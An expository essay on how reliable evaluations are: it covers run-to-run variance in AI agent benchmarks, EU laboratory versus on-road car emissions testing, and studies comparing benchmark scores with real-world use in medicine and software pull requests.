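**Sampling.** A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so every run should in principle be identical.

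Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, checked whether that happens. They ran three models in two harnesses, at two temperatures, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the spread. It also moved the test away from normal use and changed what it measured. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at 0.

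*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, happened to reveal similar instability through its design. Its simulated user speaks only after the agent's first attempt fails, so the first attempt should be the same with or without that user. Yet at temperature 0, the result of the first attempt changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

**Inference software.** Much of the remaining variation comes from the servers that run the model. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which affects rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and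 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a small difference can change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines, a company quoted in Willison (2025), identified varying server load as the main reason identical requests to a model can produce different outputs. A forum summary of its work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs on standard software and only one after the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size. The fix makes the model somewhat slower. Testers who run a model themselves can use it, but those who rent access can't control how many other customers are using the model.

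A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow into a different outcome. In one pair of runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, both at a temperature of 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

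**Computing resources.** The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and scores changed by no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the agent could use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

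Unlike sampling, a fixed memory limit shifts the score by the same amount in every run, so repeating the test won't reveal it. Another team with a larger computer may get a higher score and not know why. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and stopping the task only at a higher limit, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end the run. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed this method when they set the resources for version 4.0. Anthropic has also seen scores vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured that effect.

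### Number of runs

Suppose a new version of an agent scores 33% and the old one scored 31%. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ points, the number of runs each version needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of δ points is about:

*n* = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the middle value of σ was 1.5. At that value, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each version (2 × 2.25 × 7.84 / 4 = 8.8, rounded up), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, which is too small to establish with a single run of each system.

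Large differences between agents take fewer runs to detect. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents three times on making programs faster. The leader's score varied from 32.7% to 40.2%, but the same agents came first, second and last every time.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how an agent would do on other tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 SWE-bench tasks on average in its better harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger population, the total standard error of one run would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves a variance of 2.1² − 1.5² ≈ 2.2, so even with unlimited repeats, the choice of tasks would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points.

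A tester who can afford 500 attempts and wants only the average success rate should therefore try 500 tasks once each. By the same calculation, 100 tasks with five attempts each would give a standard error of about 3.7 points. Repeats are worth the money when the tester wants to compare versions on a fixed set of tasks or know whether an agent is consistent.

Consistency needs its own measure. The average success rate for one attempt is called pass@1. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share that it solves every time. For DeepSWE-preview in that harness:

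| Measure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At least once in five attempts (pass@5) | 52.9% |
| In one attempt, on average (pass@1) | 34.4% |
| In all five attempts (pass^5) | 15.5% |

The last figure can't be calculated from the average. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve only 0.5% of them five times in a row (0.344⁵). It solved 15.5% because it nearly always succeeds on some tasks and almost never on others.

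The choice of measure can make the same agent look good or poor. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only 14 every time (pass^3). On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. An agent handling a customer's refund gets one attempt, and the shop can't easily take back money sent by mistake, so pass@1 and pass^*k* are more relevant.

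It also helps to report which tasks vary, because a steady overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent's test five times, and the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the variation came from whether the agent finished the task, and less from the model judges.

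### What the refund shop can conclude

Suppose the agent makes the right decision in 95% of the saved transcripts. The shop can conclude that the agent applies the refund policy correctly about 95% of the time when given the information in those transcripts. It can also compare the agent with another model on the same transcripts, or check whether a new prompt has fixed a particular mistake. It can't conclude that the agent will complete 95% of refunds. If a refund takes four decisions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the agent will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

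With the simulated customer and copied database, the shop can measure how often and how consistently the agent completes a whole refund. It can also find mistakes that the transcripts couldn't show, such as paying twice after a slow response. The result applies to the mix of customers the shop chose to simulate. If the score is much lower than expected, the shop can replace the simulated customer with a script and keep the database. If the failures remain, the agent probably has trouble with the database; otherwise, it probably has trouble with the conversation.

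The pilot shows what real customers ask for and how often employees correct the agent. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of making 300 proposals without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰), so if none of the first 300 is wrong, the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 500 mistakes in a year of 50,000 requests. The shop also needs someone to check a sample of approved refunds, because a busy employee may approve a wrong one.

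The pilot can't show how the agent would perform without supervision, since an employee who corrects one mistake may prevent the next. It also can't show whether another agent would have done better, unless the shop assigns customers to the two agents at random. But the shop can save requests from the pilot as new transcripts and use them to repeat the parts that went wrong.

| Choice | Favours repeatability | In between | Favours realism |
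|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written for the test, with known answers | Generated from experts' descriptions and real examples | A random sample of real requests |
| Environment | Saved documents or records | Working copies that the tester can reset, or live search with a date limit | The live web, database or service |
| Harness | One minimal harness for every model | Several declared harnesses, with results reported separately | The software and memory features that customers will use |
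| Users | None, or a fixed script | A language model with hidden instructions | Real customers with their own problems |
| Scoring | Automatic check of the final result | Automatic checks plus a model judge | Experts, or what happened to the customer |
| Model and computer settings | Fixed model version, batch-independent software and set memory limits | Normal settings, with runs on several days | The settings, servers and computers of actual use |
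| Runs | Many repeats of the same tasks | A few repeats of many tasks | One attempt at each of many real cases |

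## Whether laboratory results hold on the road

The refund shop learns how well its test results hold in use only when it runs the pilot, and then only for a few hundred customers. European car regulators can check this for millions of cars. Since 2021, every new petrol, diesel or hybrid car in the European Union has carried a meter that records how much fuel it burns, so researchers can compare its actual consumption with its official laboratory figure. The EU has also moved part of its pollution testing onto public roads.

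### The laboratory test

In the laboratory, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers that imitate the resistance of the road. The temperature is fixed, and a driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The official emissions per kilometre are the mass of each gas divided by the distance driven. Until 2017, new models were tested using a speed sequence called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC).

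The NEDC's carbon dioxide results were highly repeatable but systematically too low. Repeated measurements could agree to within 0.5%, according to *Comparison of the Real-Driving Emissions (RDE) of a Gasoline Direct Injection (GDI) Vehicle* (2024), a study from the European Commission's research laboratories. Yet by 2017, cars emitted about 40% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, according to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024).

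The gap between laboratory and road results grew over time, so regulators could not correct for it with a fixed adjustment. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracks the gap using fuel records that drivers enter on Spritmonitor, a German website. Based on those records, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016.

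The growth mattered because the EU bases manufacturers' carbon dioxide targets on the official values. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier report with the same title, found that the official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars, measured on the NEDC scale, fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by 5.8%.

From 2017, the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which still tests cars on rollers but follows a more realistic cycle. The Commission expected it to give carbon dioxide figures 21% higher on average for the same car. A car that emits 40% more on the road than its NEDC figure would then emit about 16% more than its WLTP figure (1.40/1.21 = 1.16). The Commission expected this gap to remain because a laboratory can't reproduce everything that affects emissions on the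 road.

### A test on public roads

For nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute city air, the laboratory results were much further from reality. The limit for a new diesel car was 80 mg/km, but *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), shows older diesel models emitting up to several grams per kilometre on the road. The JRC had been reporting the problem since 2012. The public learned of it in 2015 from the scandal over Volkswagen's software that detected emissions tests.

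Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test. Testers fit the car with portable gas analysers, an exhaust flow meter, a GPS receiver and a weather station. They set the analysers to zero with nitrogen and calibrate them with gases of known concentration, then check them for drift after the trip.

The testers drive in town, on rural roads and on a motorway, in that order. The analysers measure the concentration of each pollutant and the flow meter measures how much exhaust the car produces. Multiplying the two gives the mass of pollutant at each moment. The testers add up these masses and divide the total by the distance driven.

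Testers then check whether the trip is valid. Among other things, the rules limit the temperature, the altitude gain and the load in the car. They also cap how aggressively the driver accelerates and set a minimum to prevent unusually gentle driving. Testers divide the trip into overlapping sections and compare the carbon dioxide emitted in each with the car's laboratory result. If too few sections fall within the permitted range, the trip is invalid.

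Testers reduce the pollution figure from a valid trip if the car emitted more than 1.3 times as much carbon dioxide per kilometre as in the laboratory, to allow for a demanding trip. Above 1.5 times, they divide the figure by the full ratio of road to laboratory carbon dioxide, so 120 mg/km of NOx at a ratio of 1.6 becomes 75 mg/km. The corrected figure must meet the limit for both the town section and the whole trip.

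Without these rules, a manufacturer could drive gently around a flat town on a mild day, while a critic could race the same car up a mountain with a full load. Both trips are real driving, but a regulator couldn't fairly approve or reject a car based on either. The drawback is that a pass doesn't cover driving outside the rules, such as a trip at −15 °C. Regulators introduced the road test because laboratory results were unreliable, but they still use the laboratory test to decide which road driving is normal.

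The road test seems to have worked well for NOx. The JRC has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. About 90 of them had to undergo the RDE test for approval, and all of those met the road limits. The JRC chose cars partly by risk, not at random, and drove them under the conditions in the regulation, so the results don't show how the cars perform in all conditions. But the fall in NOx emissions, from as much as several grams per kilometre, is far too large for measurement error to explain.

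### The allowance for measurement error

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so a car that meets the limit might fail because of a wrong reading. The EU therefore let road results exceed the laboratory limit by a margin. DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks: RDE Testing*, a reference page on the rules, gives the formula:

highest permitted road result = laboratory limit × (1 + margin)

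The term in brackets is the "conformity factor". For a diesel car with a NOx limit of 80 mg/km, the successive factors give:

| Stage of the rules | Factor | Highest permitted result |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d, from 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, from 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The EU had planned a margin of 0.5 for 2020 but reduced it to 0.43 before it took effect. The JRC then reviewed how accurate the instruments were and estimated that 0.32 would be enough in 2020, and 0.23 in 2021. Euro 6e set the margin at 0.10 and applies it to the measured result instead of the limit, which has much the same effect.

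The JRC attributes the reductions in the legal factor to improvements in portable equipment. One source of error is analyser drift. In the 2024 road study, which used measurements from 2015, drift produced readings of up to 9 mg/km of nitrogen dioxide on some trips, or 15% of the NOx limit for a petrol car. The rules at the time allowed a drift of 10 parts per million, and later versions reduced this to 5 and then 3.

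A margin also lets some cars over the limit pass, because it has to allow for the largest error likely under any permitted conditions, and most tests have smaller errors. With a margin of 0.43, a diesel car that emits 110 mg/km, 38% over the limit, passes if the instrument reads correctly. A smaller margin would fail more of these cars, but also more cars that comply.

Politicians disagreed about which mistake was worse. In 2018, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to introduce the factors on its own. The European Parliament then voted to end them by 30 September 2022 and use the raw results, while the Council, which represents national governments, objected that the instruments were still too inaccurate. The final NOx margin is less than half the JRC's 2021 estimate, whereas the particle margin, 0.34, matches its estimate exactly. Better instruments may explain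 some of the extra reduction for NOx, but I suspect pressure from Parliament also contributed.

### How much road results vary

For the 2024 study, seven laboratories in Italy, Germany, Poland and Sweden had driven the same Volkswagen Golf with the same portable instrument. Each used its own drivers and route, and made between two and five trips. The researchers calculated how much the results varied when a laboratory repeated its route and how much further they varied between routes. They also gave the variation in the participating laboratories' roller tests:

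| | Same route | Between routes | On rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2.9% | 6.9% | 2.1–2.3% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 23.0% | 0.0% | 20–37% |
| Number of particles | 5.8% | 9.1% | 20–22% |

The figures are standard deviations as a percentage of the average. The figure for nitrogen oxides is zero because repeat trips on one route varied so much that the researchers couldn't detect any further variation between routes. The route may still have had an effect.

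Carbon dioxide results were considerably less repeatable on the road than on laboratory rollers. Nitrogen oxide results varied a lot in both settings, with little difference between them. The comparison somewhat overstates the road test's repeatability, because all the road trips used one instrument. Results from two laboratories using different portable instruments would probably differ more.

The carbon dioxide results fell into two groups, with three laboratories near 145 g/km and four near 125. The higher results came from trips with an extra passenger, colder weather, heating or air conditioning, or harder acceleration. All were valid RDE trips. If two manufacturers had published results for this same Golf, one from each group, buyers might have thought that one manufacturer's car emitted 16% more carbon dioxide than the other's.

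This is why the researchers distinguish between checking compliance and comparing cars. A regulator checking whether a car stays within the limit should test it under a wide range of conditions, since it might exceed the limit only in some of them. Someone comparing two cars to see which is cleaner needs to test both under similar conditions. RDE is a pass-or-fail test designed to check compliance.

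A separate European guideline for comparing car models requires trips of at least 10 km in town with a warm engine, at 10 to 20 °C and an average speed of 20 to 40 km/h. Testers need at least five valid trips per model, using at least two cars of each. Five trips may still be too few. If NOx results vary by 23% between trips, as they did for the Golf, the difference between two five-trip averages has a standard error of 23% × √(2/5), or about 15%. A difference of less than about 30% between two models could then easily be due to chance.

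These results come from one petrol car, the Golf, which the laboratories kept in a garage at around 20 °C before its trips. Nitrogen oxides from a diesel car are harder to control and may depend more on the weather. Emissions from a newer car with a more complicated exhaust system could also vary more.

Measuring instruments are also difficult to compare on the road because a car's emissions change from trip to trip. *A Concept for On-Road Inter-Laboratory Correlation Exercises with Portable Emission Measurement Systems* (2025) suggests sending a reference instrument from laboratory to laboratory and running it alongside each laboratory's own instrument on the same car. Both instruments then measure the same exhaust, so the variation in driving cancels out. Similarly, giving two AI systems the same tasks cancels out the variation between tasks.

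### What the fuel meters recorded

RDE has no limit for carbon dioxide, so the official figure still comes from the WLTP laboratory test. The fuel meters show how closely that figure matches emissions on the road. A meter records all the fuel a car has burned and the distance it has covered, and the Commission converts litres of fuel into grams of carbon dioxide.

The European Commission published the first results in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. On average, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. The combined gap under the new cycle was 21.2%, which the Commission describes as about half the gap under the NEDC. This was still larger than the expected 16%.

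However, the first sample was poor. It covered only 7.2% of the cars registered that year, and Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 43% of the sample. Some manufacturers could collect readings wirelessly, while others had to wait for cars to come in for servicing. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were about 7% heavier than the average new car of their type.

Díaz and colleagues later analysed about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023, including more than 40% of the cars registered in 2021. The average gap for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, was 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Without weighting to match the cars sold, the larger dataset gives 18.5% for 2021, nearly three percentage points lower than the first report. The extra cars probably account for much of that difference, although the cars had also been on the road for longer.

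The same problem makes the rise from 18% to 19% uncertain. The data for 2023 covered only 13% of combustion cars registered that year, and the gap was close to 23% before Díaz and colleagues weighted the data to adjust for the mix of cars. An error in that adjustment could easily be as large as the rise. But the gap also grew slightly in the Spritmonitor records, which come from different drivers. A small increase seems likely, though the 2023 figure may change as more of those cars come in for servicing.

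The gap in Spritmonitor's data is smaller, about 11 to 12% for the same years. Its users are mostly private motorists who choose to record their fuel use, while the fuel meters also cover company cars.

A buyer can't predict a particular car's gap from the 19% average, because gaps vary with the manufacturer and the driver. In the Commission's first data, the average gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32% between manufacturers. Two cars with the same official figure of 145 g/km could therefore emit about 160 and 191 g/km if each matched its manufacturer's average. In an experiment cited in the 2024 road study, twenty people drove one car over a year, and its fuel consumption had a standard deviation of 14%.

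The European Environment Agency (2026) published the data for 2024 on 3 September 2026. They cover about 9 million cars and 900,000 vans registered since 2021. According to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, combustion cars registered in 2024 emitted an average of 169 g/km on the road. The most striking figures are for plug-in hybrids, which the analysis found emit on average six times what official tests claim.

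### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that its owner can charge from the mains. Its official emissions have fallen quickly, but its emissions on the road have not:

| Year of registration | Official | On the road | Ratio | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39.6 g/km | 139.4 g/km | 3.5 | European Commission |
| 2023 | 28 g/km | 138 g/km | 4.9 | T&E |
| 2024 | 24 g/km | 145 g/km | 6.0 | T&E |

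T&E wants stricter rules for plug-in hybrids, but researchers who aren't part of its campaign get similar results. Díaz and colleagues also found that these cars emitted about five times their official figure for 2023.

The laboratory can measure what a plug-in hybrid emits with a charged battery and with a flat one. To combine the two into one official figure, regulators have to assume how much of its distance the car will cover mainly on battery power. They call this share the utility factor, *u*:

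official emissions = *u* × emissions on battery power + (1 − *u*) × emissions with a flat battery

T&E's analysis of the 2023 data, as reported in Vaielettrico's *Transport & Environment*, found that the official calculation assumed 84% of driving was electric, while the actual share was 27%. Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on battery power in the test and 160 g/km with a flat battery. At 84%, its official figure is 0.16 × 160, or about 26 g/km. At 27%, the same calculation gives 0.73 × 160, or about 117 g/km.

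T&E also found that the engine often runs even in electric mode, for instance at high speed, so the cars emit about 68 g/km in that mode. Adding 0.27 × 68 brings the example to about 135 g/km. The results of 26 and 135 g/km are close to the actual 2023 averages, so this simple calculation explains most of the gap.

Measuring more precisely would have made almost no difference to the official figure. A 2% error in the 160 g/km measurement would change that figure by about 0.5 g/km, while the wrong assumption about charging changes it by 91 g/km.

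The assumption also explains why the gap keeps growing. Regulators assume that a car with a longer electric range will do a larger share of its driving on electricity, but an ICCT study of about 920,000 plug-in hybrids, described in Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, found that longer-range cars did not. If a bigger battery raises the assumed share for the example car from 84% to 88%, its official figure falls from 26 to 19 g/km, even if the owner never plugs it in.

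The gap between laboratory and road emissions affects whether Europe meets its climate targets. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions, excluding zero-emission cars, fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by only 1%. Part of the growing gap comes from plug-in hybrids, which manufacturers can count towards their targets at the official figure.

The EU reduced the assumed electric share in 2025 and plans another reduction in 2027. Ariadne, a German research consortium, considers even the 2025 assumption too optimistic. According to Vaielettrico, T&E expects plug-in hybrids to emit 18% more than their official figures even after the 2027 change. That would be about the same gap as for ordinary petrol and diesel cars, so most of the error specific to plug-in hybrids would be gone. T&E says that carmakers are lobbying to cancel the 2027 change.

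The Commission must also publish a method by the end of 2026 for using fuel-meter data to adjust manufacturers' average emissions from 2030, according to the European Environment Agency. The laboratory would supply a figure for every model and the meter data would be used to correct the average, much as real runs can be used to correct a simulator. This would make the targets better reflect real driving, but a single average would still mislead many buyers. The example car emits 160 g/km if its owner never charges it, whatever share of electric driving regulators assume, so buyers would learn more from separate figures for a full and an empty battery.

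## Whether benchmark results hold in use

AI models have no built-in measure of how well they perform in use, as cars have fuel meters to measure consumption. A company can log every conversation its chatbot has, but it can rarely tell from the log whether the advice was right or whether the customer followed it. Researchers have to set up special studies to compare benchmark results with performance in use, and these studies are far smaller than the European dataset, which covers millions of cars.

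Like any controlled test, a benchmark can measure models' performance inaccurately and still rank them correctly. The ranking is enough for a hospital choosing between two models, but deciding whether patients can rely on a model requires an accurate score.

### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image-recognition models throughout the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by following the original method as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in about the same period, and gave workers on the same online marketplace the original instructions for checking labels. Then they tested existing models, old and new, on 10,000 of these images.

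Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point of that. A more likely suspect was reuse, since researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years. But in that case the latest models, which came out of the most rounds of tuning, should have lost the most, and they tended to lose slightly less. The results closely followed a straight line:

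new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score 57.5%, so a 10-point lead grew to 11.1 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, models scored almost the same as they had on the old images. A detail of how people selected photographs had changed the scores by about as much as five years of progress in the field.

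The order of the models hardly changed. The model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but their original scores were only 0.4 points apart and both got 72.2% on the new images. The original scores ranged from 21% to 83%, which helped preserve the order because, as with the robot simulators, systems are easy to rank consistently when they differ widely in performance.

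Neither set of photographs is a sample of the images a working system would receive. The experiment measured how much a score changes when someone carefully repeats the process of building a test, and moving from a test to use is normally a much bigger change.

### The argument for trusting rankings

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes from results like these that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but model rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. For example, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that they made as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained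 the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

ImageNot shows that a good design stays good when someone retrains it on new data. This is less useful to buyers of language models than it sounds, because they get a model that its developer has already trained.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text that evaluators can't inspect, so one model may have seen far more test-like material than another. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This compares what the models could do more fairly, but a customer who will use a model as sold still needs to know how it performs without the extra training.

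Combining many tasks into one leaderboard can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats B on the first two and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Someone then adds two weaker models, which finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average is still 1.67. B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way.

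### Medical advice, with and without a patient

An exam question includes the facts a model needs, but patients have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms at home. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

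When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cases, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of them and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

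The transcripts show that correct answers were lost both during the conversations and afterwards. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, some 26 points less than when they had the whole case. Users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users added more later. Users' final answers then included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations had. The models typically suggested about two conditions, and 34% of their suggestions were right, compared with 39% of the conditions users finally listed. Users were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

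The models sometimes contributed to the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The three models also changed places depending on the measure:

| Model | Names a relevant condition alone | Names one when talking to a user | Chooses the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
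| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ ranked last when the models named conditions on their own and first in conversation. But its 7.5-point lead over GPT-4o in conversation could be chance, because each conversation figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The study gives no good reason to trust the models-alone ranking, but it doesn't disprove it.

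A conventional benchmark predicted users' performance even less well. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well people using them did on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

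### Simulated patients

The refund shop's second test used a language model to play the customer, so it matters whether such simulations behave like people. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, ten times for each combination of case and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did.

The simulation overestimated people's performance by different amounts on different cases, so an evaluator couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one case than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better on average at choosing an action, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. These estimates are rough because each rests on ten cases, but even the upper end of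 their ranges is well below the 10 points expected if simulated patients tracked real ones perfectly.

The simulated patients were also much more consistent than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, they chose the right action either all ten times or never, whereas real users with the same case and model often disagreed. This made the simulation less realistic, though a tester would probably value its repeatability. Testing with a simulated customer can still reveal that a shop's agent pays a refund twice, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how often real customers will get the right refund.

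This comparison covers only one simulation method, with one model playing the patient. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The assistants were 2024 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people would get better results from them.

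The gap also depends on what counts as success. It is about 60 points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing what to do, which may matter more to patients. For Llama 3, the gap in choosing an action was too small to rule out chance.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In software, the test and the real decision can apply to the same piece of work. An agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. A benchmark runs automatic tests on the change, whereas the project's maintainers read it and decide whether to merge it.

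METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, first made this comparison on a small scale. *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average to resolve. The model passed the human authors' tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the issue asked for. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time it takes to do the work from scratch. A user who can spend that time would find the agent much more useful than one who needs changes that are ready to merge.

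METR (2026) repeated the comparison with actual maintainers, four people from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some rejected changes violated only the project's style rules, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

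The maintainers' decisions were unreliable. METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

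Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers were too strict to the same degree with the agents' changes and the human ones. If some maintainers recognised the human changes, 68% is too high and the adjustment too small. The human changes had also been through rounds of comments before the projects merged them, while each agent had one attempt. METR says its result doesn't show a limit on what agents can do, since better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the rejected changes.

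Failing the tests was more reliable evidence about a change than passing them. Maintainers reviewed some failed changes covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. With so few issues, the true rate of wrong rejections could be 15%, but even then a fail would be much more reliable than a pass.

There is less evidence on whether rankings hold. Maintainers reviewed 60 passing changes from Claude Opus 4 and 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher. Most of its extra passing changes worked, but the maintainers found them badly written. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best Claude models but was weaker on code quality. A lead of a few points on the tests is therefore weak evidence of which agent's work maintainers would prefer.

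METR also found that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. Comparing only the leading model of each period shrinks the difference to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The blog Entropic Thoughts concluded from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The data cover only five models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and are too limited to support such a strong claim.

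### What a merge shows

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, people accept a far larger share of coding agents' work than METR's maintainers did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of roughly 33,600 pull requests by agents. Both results can be true because GitHub users choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask for corrections, and many of their projects are probably less strict than the ones METR studied.

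The GitHub figures are also a poor way to rank agents, because users choose which jobs to give each one. Projects merged 81% of the new features proposed by OpenAI's Codex and 38% of those proposed by Copilot. Codex may be better, or its users may have asked for easier features and approved them more readily.

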